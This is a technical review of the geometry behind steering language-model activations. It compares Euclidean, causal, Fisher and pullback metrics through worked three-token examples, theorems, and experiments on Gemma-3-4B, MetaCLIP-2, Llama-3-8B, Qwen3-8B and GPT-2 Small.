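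Their steering results are also modest. Adding the causal direction steadily moved the log odds the right way for many concepts, but it gave limited control over the generated text, and that control depended heavily on tokenisation and context.

### Log odds are not probabilities

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the odds *within* each pair of tokens stay the same, so the total probability of French words can still change. If we add a fifth word to the example, the English "ruler", with γ = (0, 0), no gender and no French counterpart in the vocabulary, the covariance shrinks by a fifth and the steering direction stays the same. If all five words start out equally likely, French has a probability of 40%. Adding 2 × (1, −1) to λ raises the scores of "queen" and "reine" by 2, lowers those of "king" and "roi" by 2, and leaves the score of "ruler" unchanged. "Roi"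 remains exactly as likely as "king", and "reine" as likely as "queen", but the probability of French rises to 47% because the English word "ruler" has lost most of its probability.

Park and a partly different group of colleagues made this point about his earlier work in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026). A guarantee about log odds is not quite the right one for someone who wants an edit to leave the language of the output unchanged.

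### Why Euclidean geometry often works anyway

The symmetry argument shows that a model's predictions don't fix the angles in its representation space, but a particular training process might. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen.

In their simplified model of language, a context settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token settles all of them. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open.

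The first concerns tokens that a context rules out. For such a token's probability to approach zero, the dot product between a concept's direction in the representation space and its direction in the unembedding space has to keep growing. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent achieves this by turning the two vectors towards each other until they are parallel. They prove this for a reduced problem with a single concept, assuming the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long.

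The second step uses unrelated concepts. If gender and language are unrelated, telling the model that the text is French shouldn't change the odds of "queen" over "king". Those odds depend on the dot product of the representation with the unembedding direction for gender, so the shift in the representation must be perpendicular to that direction. By the first step, the shift is also parallel to the unembedding direction for language. The two unembedding directions are therefore perpendicular in the ordinary Euclidean sense, so the Euclidean product is a causal inner product and adding γ_W is the right edit.

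In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between a concept's directions in the two spaces was between 0.97 and 0.99. The evidence from LLaMA-2 was weaker. When Jiang and colleagues compared translated sentence pairs with the 27 word concepts, each language pair aligned best with the matching or similar concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. They note that the conditions can fail in real models. Park and colleagues' result for Gemma-2B looks like such a failure, so one can't rely on Euclidean angles in a new model without checking.

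### Concepts without word pairs

Many concepts that people want to steer have no token pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give the example of truthfulness. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single word makes it false. They also point out that a pair can stand for several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter, and rank in a deck of cards.

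The restriction to concepts with natural opposites is the easier one to lift. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to concepts without opposites, such as "is an animal", and estimates representations of more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The theory still excludes truthfulness as long as it requires a concept to show in individual words.

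Nguyen and Leng instead start from pairs of contrasting prompts. They take the difference d between the two activations in each pair, divide it by its length, and add up the results. If the normalised differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution (roughly a bell curve on a sphere) centred on the true direction, the direction of this sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate. The choice of metric affects only how length is measured, and they tried both the Euclidean length and the causal one, √(dᵀCov(γ)d).

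On the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat models, the two lengths gave almost the same directions, and both were close to the plain mean difference. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the unembedding matrix, whose singular values lie in a narrow range, so the causal metric stretches all directions by similar amounts. This fits Park and colleagues' observation that Euclidean angles work fairly well in LLaMA-2.

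However, the comparison is a weak test, because the metric only sets the weight of each difference in a sum. Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W instead multiplies the direction by an inverse matrix, which magnifies any unevenness. Nguyen and Leng also steered LLaMA-2 at the last layer with gender, capitalisation and French-to-Spanish, but they compared their method with principal component analysis, which moved gender and capitalisation the wrong way. That result shows the value of averaging differences but doesn't distinguish between the two metrics.

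### Which changes of coordinates count?

Park and colleagues leave intermediate-layer activations, where most steering takes place, to future work. Extending their argument to those layers requires deciding which changes of coordinates leave the model "the same".

Yao and colleagues want every claim about representations to specify a group of allowed transformations. Arbitrary invertible maps preserve the dimension of a subspace but not angles, while rotations and uniform rescaling preserve both. A claim is more informative about the model if it holds under a larger group. The group must at least include every parameter change that the architecture allows without changing the model's output.

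They argue that once Park and colleagues write down their inner product, the disagreement with Golechha and colleagues becomes a precise question about which inner product makes which concepts orthogonal. That is a fair reason to state the metric explicitly, but it doesn't settle the dispute. By the covariance formula, causal orthogonality is preserved under every invertible A, but the orthogonality that whitening gives to arbitrary sets of words would be too.

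Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, choose the largest group, all invertible linear maps, at every layer. If a hidden representation h is replaced with Ah, and the rest of the network first multiplies by A⁻¹, the output stays the same for any invertible A. In their view, Euclidean angles inside a network therefore have no special status. However, the rewritten network may no longer have the original transformer design, and under Yao and colleagues' minimum requirement we wouldn't have to count it as the same model. How much one distrusts Euclidean length in the residual stream depends on which of these positions one takes.

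Hu and colleagues' replacement is the atomic inner product. They treat each representation as a sum of a few "atoms" from a large dictionary, and ask for an inner product under which different atoms are orthogonal and all have the same length. With the atoms as the columns of a matrix D (unrelated to the diagonal matrix above), the answer is

S = c²(DDᵀ)⁻¹

where c is the common length. This is the first step of Park and colleagues' derivation with atoms in place of concept directions, and the equal lengths again come from an assumption, here that nothing distinguishes one atom from another.

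Every dictionary with exactly as many independent atoms as dimensions is orthogonal under its own S, so we learn nothing about the atoms from their orthogonality. Useful dictionaries have many more atoms than dimensions, which means some atoms must overlap. Hu and colleagues therefore require the largest normalised overlap between two atoms to stay below 1/(2K − 1), where K is the largest number of atoms active at once. Below this limit, different combinations of atoms can't produce the same vector. At K = 50 the limit is about 0.01.

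COAST's basic damage measure from the previous section, before any weighting by activation, was the average of ffᵀ over the features f to be protected. If those features are the dictionary atoms, this average is DDᵀ up to a constant, and S is the inverse of DDᵀ. The same dictionary thus gives two opposite metrics for edits, because COAST treats its vectors as probes that read a representation, while Hu and colleagues treat theirs as displacements that add up to a representation. A sparse autoencoder has both kinds of vector, encoder weights that read and decoder weights that write, so one could at least keep the two separate.

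Hu and colleagues tested how well different autoencoders reconstruct activations and how distinguishable their atoms are, but they didn't steer any models. They matched atoms to the basic units of meaning in HowNet, a hand-annotated dictionary of concepts. In three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, a single atom was enough to capture only about 1% of these units, and most units needed more than six. Hu and colleagues suggest that an edit along one direction may reach only part of a concept while disturbing others that share its atoms.

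## Should distance be measured by the change in the model's predictions?

The causal inner product uses one fixed matrix for the whole space. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (ICML 2026), Park and colleagues instead count two final-layer representations as close when they lead to similar predictions, as measured by KL divergence. The resulting metric changes from one representation to the next.

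### From KL divergence to a metric

The softmax gives token y the probability

P(y | λ) = exp(λᵀγ_y − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ_y exp(λᵀγ_y)

The function A makes the probabilities sum to one. If we compare the log probability of the same token under λ and under another representation λ′, the difference is

log P(y | λ) − log P(y | λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − (λ′ − λ)ᵀγ_y

The KL divergence is the average of this difference over tokens drawn from the first prediction. Only γ_y varies from token to token, so averaging replaces it with φ(λ) = E[γ | λ], the mean of the unembedding vectors weighted by their current probabilities:

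KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)ᵀ(λ′ − λ)

Differentiating A shows that φ(λ) is also the gradient of A. The right-hand side is therefore the height of A at λ′ above the plane that touches A at λ. This height is called a Bregman divergence, and it is never negative because A is convex. *Statistical exponential families* (2009) gives the same identity for a class of distributions that includes the softmax, and lists squared Euclidean and squared Mahalanobis distances as Bregman divergences too. Those two distances come from quadratic functions, which have the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of the softmax's A varies with λ.

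For a small step Δλ, the gap is approximately ½ΔλᵀHΔλ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of A, or equivalently the rate at which φ changes with λ. A small step d changes P(y | λ) by P(y | λ)(γ_y − φ)ᵀd, so

H = Σ_y P(y | λ)(γ_y − φ)(γ_y − φ)ᵀ = Cov[γ | λ]

This is the Fisher metric of the softmax. Entesari and colleagues point out that dᵀHd equals the variance of the score changes that d causes, with each token weighted by its current probability. A step that changes only the scores of very unlikely tokens therefore has a length close to zero under this metric.

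Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gives a mathematical reason to prefer this metric. By Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher metric is, up to scale, the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same under every transformation that preserves statistical information. But the theorem treats tokens as labels without meaning. If "large" and "small" start out equally likely, moving 5% of the probability from "big" to "large" counts as exactly as much change as moving it from "big" to "small". An edit that is minimal in this sense keeps the predictions close to the original, but it may not keep the meaning of the text as close.

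### Three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (1, 2) for "friend". The first two form a counterfactual pair for gender, and "friend" is neutral. The probe is β = (1, 0), the "mother" vector minus the "father" vector, so βᵀλ is the log odds of "mother" over "father". The model currently gives "father" a probability of 0.8 and the other two tokens 0.1 each.

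The mean unembedding vector is φ = (0.2, 0.2), and the covariance is

H = [[0.16, 0.16], [0.16, 0.36]]

Under the Fisher metric, the smallest step that changes the probe's reading by a given amount points along H⁻¹β, which is proportional to (2.25, −1). A step d changes the log probability of "friend" by (γ_friend − φ)ᵀd = 0.8d₁ + 1.8d₂. The Fisher step (2.25, −1) therefore changes it by 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, while the Euclidean step (1, 0) raises it by 0.8.

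For the causal inner product, the covariance over the vocabulary is (2/9) × [[1, 1], [1, 4]], and the step is proportional to (4, −1). Each step in the table raises the probe's reading by 1, and the last column gives its squared length under H.

| Metric | Step | Change in log probability of "friend" | dᵀHd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1, 0) | +0.80 | 0.160 |
| Causal | (1, −0.25) | +0.35 | 0.103 |
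| Fisher | (1, −0.44) | 0 | 0.089 |

The causal metric is the Fisher metric H evaluated at λ = 0 and then used at every λ. At λ = 0, every token's score is zero, so the prediction is uniform and Cov[γ | λ] is the plain covariance over the vocabulary.

In this example, that shortcut is harmless whenever "father" and "mother" are equally likely. Per unit of change in the reading, the second component of the Fisher step is minus half of the share that "father" has of the pair's total probability. That share is 8/9 at the start, which gives −0.44, whereas a share of 1/2 gives the causal value of −0.25. A real model usually puts most of the probability on a handful of tokens, which is far from the uniform prediction on which the causal metric is based.

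### Repeating the step

H describes the geometry only near the current λ. Once the edit has moved λ, the probabilities have changed and so has H. Park and colleagues therefore take a small step that solves

HΔλ = εβ

then recompute H at the new representation, and repeat. They call this dual steering. Since HΔλ is the resulting change in φ, the procedure moves φ along a straight line, from φ(λ₀) to φ(λ₀) + tβ, while λ itself generally follows a curve. φ is the "dual" coordinate of the prediction. Euclidean steering adds the probe to λ and dual steering adds it to φ. The unembedding vectors live in the same space as φ, and so does a probe on λ, which makes the second addition the legitimate one.

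In the example, φ = (P(mother) + P(friend), 2P(friend)). Adding a multiple of (1, 0) to φ changes only the first coordinate, so the probability of "friend" stays at exactly 0.1, however far the edit goes. The other methods preserve this probability less well over long distances. The next table shows the probability of "friend" when the edit has made "father" and "mother" equally likely, and when it has reversed their original odds of eight to one.

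| Edit | Equal odds | Reversed odds |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean direction | 33% | 47% |
| First Fisher direction, never updated | 7% | 2% |
| Causal direction | 15% | 10% |
| Dual steering | 10% | 10% |

The Fisher direction is the best of the three fixed directions for a tiny step, but if it is held fixed over the whole distance, it nearly eliminates "friend". The causal direction corrects too little on the first half of the path and too much on the second, and it ends up in exactly the right place for reversed odds only because these errors happen to cancel. If the edit went on until "mother" had 99% of the pair's probability, the causal direction would leave "friend" with 3%.

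The quadratic form is also inaccurate for long edits. Going from probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) has a KL divergence of 1.46, while ½ΔλᵀHΔλ with the initial H gives 0.89. For small steps the approximation is very good. Picozzi compared predicted and measured divergence for 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt in 11 models, after carrying the Fisher metric back to earlier layers. The ratios had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

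### What dual steering minimises

Park and colleagues prove an optimality theorem in two parts. The first minimizes the change in the whole prediction, KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ), over all representations λ whose reading βᵀλ equals a target c. Moving λ along a direction v that doesn't affect the reading changes the divergence at the rate (φ(λ) − φ(λ₀))ᵀv. At the minimum this rate is zero for every such v, so φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) must be a multiple of β. If a minimum exists, it therefore lies on the path of dual steering. This part holds for any vector β, whether or not βᵀλ measures anything meaningful.

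The second part concerns everything *except* the target concept, and it needs two assumptions:

1. The probe is exact. The probability of the concept is s(βᵀλ + b) at every λ, with s the logistic function.
2. The prediction is concept-factorisable. One can generate a token by first drawing its off-target content ("parent", "sibling", "friend") and then, if the content belongs to a pair, drawing the gender with the same odds for every pair.

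Under the second assumption, the divergence splits into two terms:

KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m₀ × KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

Here m₀ is the total probability of all paired tokens before the edit. Under the first assumption, every λ with the required reading gives the same concept distribution, so the first term is constant. Minimising the total divergence is therefore equivalent to minimising the off-target divergence.

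Together the assumptions are quite demanding. The log odds within a pair are λᵀ(γ¹ − γ⁰), where γ¹ and γ⁰ are the vectors of its two tokens. For these to equal βᵀλ + b at λ₀ and at every λ with the target reading, γ¹ − γ⁰ must equal β for every pair. The theory behind the causal inner product requires only that the differences be positive multiples of a common direction, and even that holds approximately in real models. Wang and colleagues use a similar condition and also describe it as all pairs having the same log odds. Park and colleagues accept that factorisation may fail in practice, and argue that the difference between the two steering methods doesn't depend on it.

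The theorem guarantees that dual steering minimizes the unwanted change in predictions, but that minimum may be above zero. With three tokens in two dimensions, every set of nonzero probabilities corresponds to some λ, so dual steering could leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Gemma-3-4B has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so there may be no λ that produces the ideal prediction.

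The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀) splits in the same form, except that the weight on the concept term is the probability of the paired tokens *after* the edit. An edit can therefore reduce the divergence by moving probability out of the pairs. In the example, reversing the odds while minimising this divergence raises the probability of "friend" from 10% to 36%. Park and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why Euclidean steering leaks probability to unrelated tokens. Moving λ in a straight line solves the corresponding problem in which the probe reads φ instead of λ and the order of the divergence is reversed. For very small steps the order makes no difference, because both divergences have the same H.

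### When the model is nearly certain

φ is an average of unembedding vectors, so it can never leave the region they span (their convex hull). In the example, this region is the triangle with corners at the three tokens. Dual steering moves φ to the right from (0.2, 0.2) until it approaches the side where the first coordinate is 1. On that side "father" has probability zero, and no finite λ produces that.

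A similar problem can arise at the start. Park and colleagues describe a context where only "father" and "uncle" have non-negligible probability. The covariance then contains variation between those two tokens but almost none between "father" and "mother", so H is close to singular and HΔλ = εβ has no usable solution.

Their remedy is to solve (H + αI)v = β, with α = 0.005, and move a fixed distance along v, which adds a small multiple of the Euclidean metric to the Fisher metric. At the example's starting point, the added term hardly matters, since "friend" gains only 0.01 in log probability per unit of concept change. But if "father" has a probability of 0.998 and the other two have 0.001 each, H is so small that α outweighs much of it. The step becomes (1, −0.22) instead of the exact Fisher step of (1, −0.50), and "friend" gains 0.55. The first steps therefore get closer to Euclidean ones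 as the prediction becomes more certain.

Park and colleagues observe that the regularised steps first spread the prediction over more tokens, which raises the variance along the concept until H, rather than the regularisation term, mostly determines the step. In their measurements, the actual change in φ aligned poorly with β at first, then better, then worse again as φ neared the far edge of the region.

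Regularising with I also makes the result depend partly on the choice of coordinates, because H transforms correctly under any change of coordinates and I doesn't. Picozzi tested a regularised Fisher step under many reparameterisations of the activations. Transforming the regularising matrix along with everything else recovered the original direction to within 10⁻¹², but resetting that matrix to the identity each time changed the direction substantially.

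### Tests on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on two open models. With the language model Gemma-3-4B, they steered base verbs towards the third person, the "-ing" form and the past tense, and English words towards French. They built more than 300 token pairs for these concepts and took contexts from 10,000 web texts. They kept only contexts where the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

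MetaCLIP-2 scores how well images match a caption. The caption's vector serves as λ, and a collection of images replaces the vocabulary. The two collections were generated pictures of coloured shapes and COCO, a standard set of photographs. The concepts included blue to red, circles to triangles, dog to cat and carrot to broccoli. A picture of a cat with a bicycle is paired with one of a dog with a bicycle, while a picture with both a cat and a dog counts as neutral.

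For the probe, Park and colleagues tried two vectors. The primal mean difference is the ordinary one, δ, computed from the representations λ. The dual mean difference subtracts the average φ of one group from that of the other. They steered with each until the concept's probability reached 0.9999, and compared the methods at equal concept probability along the way. They used three measures of off-target drift:

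- the total probability of all paired tokens, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after the edit
- the shift in the ranking of off-target tokens, computed from the reciprocals of their ranks and weighted by their original probabilities

With the dual mean difference as the probe, dual steering did better on all three measures in both the language model and the image model. In one context, "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering put much of it on "to" along the way. Euclidean steering of "a photo of one cat" towards dogs made the picture with both animals the top result at intermediate strengths.

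Dual steering is designed to minimise almost the same quantity as the second measure, so doing better on it mainly shows that the theorem's result still holds despite the regularisation and the violated assumptions. The assumptions were violated because the probe reading alone didn't determine the concept's probability, which was lower for dual-steered representations than for natural contexts at the same reading. All three measures also concern a single next-token prediction, in contexts where the model already gave fairly high probability to a verb or a word in one language.

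### Why adding the mean difference sometimes works

Euclidean steering along the primal mean difference was a much stronger competitor. For several concepts, it kept the total probability of the paired tokens roughly constant and the off-target divergence low. Park and colleagues explain that when this total is constant, so is the first term of the reversed divergence, and Euclidean steering then effectively minimises the off-target term. The ranking of off-target tokens could still shift considerably, so they prefer dual steering even in these cases.

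In the three-token example, suppose the model predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in every context without the concept and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in every context with it. The dual mean difference is then (0.7, 0), a multiple of the probe β, and the primal mean difference is about (4.16, −1.04), a multiple of (4, −1). Adding the primal mean difference to a "father" context gives exactly a "mother" context, with "friend" back at 10%. Adding a multiple of the dual mean difference instead raises "friend" to 47% by the time the odds are reversed.

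The primal mean difference is a displacement, while the dual mean difference is a covector. Most practitioners add the primal one, so dual steering's clearest advantage is over a kind of Euclidean steering that few people use.

Even with the right displacement, the probability of "friend" rises to 15% at the halfway point. A straight line in λ multiplies the two predictions together (each raised to some power) and rescales the result, so a token that is moderately likely in both contexts gains on tokens that are likely in only one. Park and colleagues found the same effect when they interpolated between "a black dog" and "a white dog" in MetaCLIP-2, where the midpoint strongly favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog. A straight line in φ averages the two predictions instead, and "friend" stays at 10% throughout. There is therefore more reason to use dual steering when stopping halfway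 than when making the full change.

### The Fisher metric as a penalty

Entesari and colleagues apply the metric to the problem of raising a reward, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector u to λ at every position of a response and adjusts these vectors over many sampled responses. A penalty of ½uᵀHu at each position limits the size of the edits. They average H over the unedited model's responses and keep it fixed, so the penalty resembles the never-updated direction in the example rather than dual steering.

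On four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, MISVO had the highest average reward, or tied for it, in six of seven combinations of model and task. It was compared with an earlier method of adjusting the same vectors, and with sampling the same number of responses and keeping the best. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the metric. A smaller experiment with 100 prompts on the 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 comes closer, because it changes only the penalty. The last column gives the KL divergence summed over the positions of a response.

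| Penalty | Reward | Euclidean length of the edit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| KL divergence itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |

Keeping the best of 256 ordinary samples gave 8.89. The Fisher penalty did better than no penalty, with less than a third of the divergence. Its lead over the Euclidean penalty is harder to interpret, because the Euclidean penalty was so strong that the edits were a seventh as long and barely changed the prediction. A weaker one would have allowed larger edits and perhaps a higher reward. Penalising the divergence directly worked badly, even though H only approximates it. Entesari and colleagues don't explain why, but they warn elsewhere that the gradient of the full divergence is noisy when estimated from samples.

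## What is the right metric at an intermediate layer?

Most steering edits change a representation many layers before the output. The Fisher metric H applies to the final representation λ, so it can't directly measure an edit that the remaining layers will transform. In FishBack, Wang and colleagues pull H back through those layers to the one being edited.

### Carrying the metric back through the network

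Let x be the representation at the edited layer and f the function that the remaining layers compute, so that λ = f(x). A small displacement d in x changes λ by approximately Jd. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of λ changes with each coordinate of x. Putting Jd into the quadratic form for the KL divergence gives

KL ≈ ½ (Jd)ᵀH(Jd) = ½ dᵀGd, where G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric. The probe needs the same treatment. A probe β on the final representation changes its reading by βᵀJd, so at the edited layer it acts as a probe with weights q = Jᵀβ. The formula for the smallest edit then gives

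d = ρG⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

The three-token example from the previous section shows what the Jacobian contributes. Suppose that one more layer sits below the output and computes λ = (x₁ + x₂, x₂). The probe for "mother" over "father", β = (1, 0), becomes q = (1, 1), and

G = [[0.16, 0.32], [0.32, 0.84]]

Each edit in the table raises the probe's reading by 1.

| Metric used at x | Step in x | Resulting step in λ | Change in log probability of "friend" | dᵀGd |
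|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | +1.70 | 0.410 |
| H, not carried back | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.80 | 0.160 |
| Pullback, G | (1.44, −0.44) | (1, −0.44) | 0 | 0.089 |

When J and H are invertible, G⁻¹Jᵀβ equals J⁻¹H⁻¹β, so the pullback step produces exactly the Fisher step that was optimal at the final layer. Editing earlier therefore can't change this one prediction with a smaller step in λ under the Fisher metric. If J isn't invertible, some steps in λ can't be produced, and the smallest step that makes the change will be the same size or larger.

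G also measures only the next-token prediction at the edited position. An edit at an early layer affects later positions through attention, and G doesn't measure those effects.

### When the cheapest edit also spares other tokens

The formula minimises the change in the whole prediction, including the change the editor wants. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the concept is separable, the same edit also minimises the off-target change to second order. The argument and assumptions are the same as in the dual steering theorem. The probe's reading must determine the concept's probability, and the odds between the two forms must be the same for every pair, such as "run" and "runs", both in the original prediction and in every prediction that an edit of the required size can produce.

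The condition must also hold away from the starting point. Suppose the difference vectors of two pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the later layers can only produce final representations of the form (t, 2t). At t = 0 both pairs have even odds and the condition holds, but at any other t their log odds are t and 2t, and it fails.

The off-target divergence has three parts, which measure changes in the total probability of the paired tokens, in how that probability is divided among the pairs, and in the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens. The experiments measure only the last part, after rescaling the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one. Its weight in the theorem is 1 − m₀, where m₀ is the total probability of the paired tokens before the edit.

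Wang and colleagues write that m₀ is small throughout their evaluation, which would make the last part dominant. This is hard to reconcile with their selection rule, taken from the dual-steering tests, which requires paired tokens to have a combined probability of at least 0.7. The last part's weight is then at most 0.3. A good score is still a useful empirical result, but it follows from the theorem much less directly than they suggest.

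### Why G is almost singular

A prediction usually concentrates on a few tokens. If only ten tokens had nonzero probability, H would have at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. The layers between the intermediate layer and the output can make the eigenvalues more uneven. If a layer has Jacobian A and the metric at its output is M, the metric at its input is AᵀMA. The metric's condition number (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) can therefore grow at each layer by a factor of up to the square of A's condition number.

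GPT-2 Small is small enough that G can be computed exactly. G's condition number was between 49 and 95 million at the four layers that Wang and colleagues examined. They also calculated the effective rank, a count of the directions that matter, which equals the full dimension if all eigenvalues are equal and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. The median was 18 of 768 (about 2%) at layer 3 and 131 (about 17%) at layer 11.

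The closest multiple of the identity differed from G by more than 97% at every layer, in relative Frobenius norm. That figure sounds more extreme than it is, and the effective rank is more informative, because even a matrix with equal nonzero eigenvalues in half of its directions and zeros in the other half would differ by 71%.

Inverting G directly would make the edit very large along directions with tiny eigenvalues. If the probe has a component along a direction whose eigenvalue is zero, an edit can change the probe's reading while having zero size under G, so the minimum is meaningless. Wang and colleagues therefore use the same remedy as dual steering and replace G with G + αI. They set α to the median positive eigenvalue so that the edit doesn't depend on the units of the activations. Along directions with eigenvalues much smaller than α, the regularised edit is approximately proportional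 to the Euclidean one.

### How the edit is actually computed

Both G and q change as x moves, so FishBack takes 30 steps and, on GPT-2 Small, recomputes both at every step. To test how accurate the computed directions are, Wang and colleagues built a synthetic softmax model in which they could find the true KL-minimising direction. The median step was 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which their bound guarantees the quadratic approximation, yet the median cosine between the computed and true directions was at least 0.997. However, the synthetic model is much simpler than a transformer.

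For an 8-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian alone would take thousands of Jacobian-vector products at every step. FishBack never writes down G, and only computes products Gv in three stages:

1. It moves x slightly forwards and backwards along v and runs the remaining layers, which gives Jv.
2. It multiplies the result by H, using only the 1,000 most probable tokens.
3. It runs one backward pass, which multiplies by Jᵀ.

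Multiplying G by 70 random vectors gives outputs that are weighted towards the directions in which G is large. FishBack computes an orthogonal basis for the span of these outputs, reduces G to a 70 × 70 matrix in that basis, and keeps the 50 leading directions for the regularised inverse. It does this once, at the starting point, then updates only H and q. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much compute and gave less accurate results, because the estimation noise outweighed the benefit.

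Within the retained directions, the median effective rank on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B was 3 to 6. Wang and colleagues conclude that 50 directions capture almost all of G. The measurement can't quite establish this, because it excludes the directions the approximation discarded.

Wang and colleagues depart from the formula in one more way. They were concerned that the solved direction might have so small a component along q that reaching the target would need impractically large steps. So they split the direction into a part along q and a part perpendicular to q, and recombine the two in fixed proportions, so that the cosine with q is always 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models. But the solved directions on the larger models already had median cosines of 0.68 to 0.87 with q. Fixing the cosine at 0.5 therefore moves the representation 1.6 to 3 times as far perpendicular to q, per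 unit of movement along q, as the solved direction would. The experiments test this modified edit, which the optimality theorem doesn't cover.

### The comparison at equal concept change

The three concepts are the verb forms from the dual-steering tests: the third person, the "-ing" form and the past tense. For each concept, Wang and colleagues scanned between 44,000 and 166,000 web texts for suitable contexts and used 50 per layer on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and 100 on Qwen3-8B. They steered each context until the target form had 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the paired tokens' probability, using bisection to find each point exactly. The design is careful because every method is scored at the same effect on the target.

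The table compares FishBack with five other methods. CAA adds the mean difference δ, and ActAdd adds the activation difference between a single pair of prompts. ITI uses probes on individual attention heads, ReFT learns a direction by training, and Representation Surgery is Singh and colleagues' affine edit. Each entry is the median ratio of a method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. The table covers four layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the other two models.

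| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of the five, chosen for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with a Euclidean metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the most informative about the metric because it removes only the sideways correction and keeps the probe, the repeated steps and the calibration. On GPT-2 Small, the correction reduced off-target divergence in 80% of cases, though typically by a modest amount. On Llama-3-8B, the median gain was larger, but the Euclidean version did better in more than a quarter of cases.

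The mean difference was the strongest competitor on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B it came closer to FishBack than the Euclidean version did, although the two comparisons use different cases. This fits the earlier point that δ is a displacement, while q is a covector that the Euclidean version adds as if it were a displacement.

These ratios include only cases where both methods reach the target. ActAdd reached just 13% of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68 to 75% of targets, depending on the layer, and the Euclidean version reached 23 to 36%. The ratio of 2.45 is therefore based on 165 of about 600 cases. FishBack's higher success rate on that model is a separate advantage.

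The score also favours FishBack by design because it is a KL divergence on the next token. FishBack minimises something close to this, and the other five methods don't. Wang and colleagues argue that adding concepts couldn't change the main result, since a Euclidean step never gives a lower KL divergence than a pullback step under the quadratic approximation. But verb endings are unusually convenient concepts because they show up in a single token and come in clean pairs, and the chosen contexts already call for a verb. Refusal and truthfulness have none of these properties. The experiments also don't measure whether the steered model writes better text.

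### Does the gain disappear near the output?

The advantage largely vanished about three quarters of the way through the two larger models. After correction for multiple testing, 1 of 18 comparisons was significant at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. GPT-2 Small showed the opposite trend, with all 18 comparisons significant at layer 11, the deepest one tested.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a flatter metric, which leaves less to correct. On Qwen3-8B the condition number does fall steadily with depth, from 120,000 at layer 6 to 2,900 at layer 27. The explanation fits Llama-3-8B less well. Its condition number is about 4,000 at both layer 16 and layer 24, yet 10 of 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16.

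The fixed cosine may be part of the reason. For a given movement along q, the regularised cost is quadratic in the sideways distance, so moving twice the optimal distance sideways gives the same cost as not moving sideways at all. At the deepest layers, the fixed cosine makes the sideways distance about 2.5 times the solved distance on Llama-3-8B and 3 times on Qwen3-8B, compared with 1.6 to 2 times at the earlier layers. This is only suggestive, because the optimal distance under G itself, without the regularisation, is somewhat longer. Running the experiment with the solved direction unchanged would show whether the fixed cosine contributes.

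Wang and colleagues also tested H at the edited layer without carrying it back through the later layers. This did worse than the pullback metric at all four layers tested in GPT-2 Small, by median factors of 1.35 to 2.72, and at all three in Qwen3-8B, by 1.41 to 3.56. On Llama-3-8B, too few cases reached all four targets for a firm conclusion. The gap mostly widened towards the output, which is surprising because there are fewer layers there to carry H through, and they offer no mechanism. The test's construction may also make H look worse than it is. On the larger models, the solved direction under H had a cosine of 0.90 to 0.95 with q, so it was close to the Euclidean direction. The construction forces that cosine down to 0.5, which multiplies the small part perpendicular to q by about four to five.

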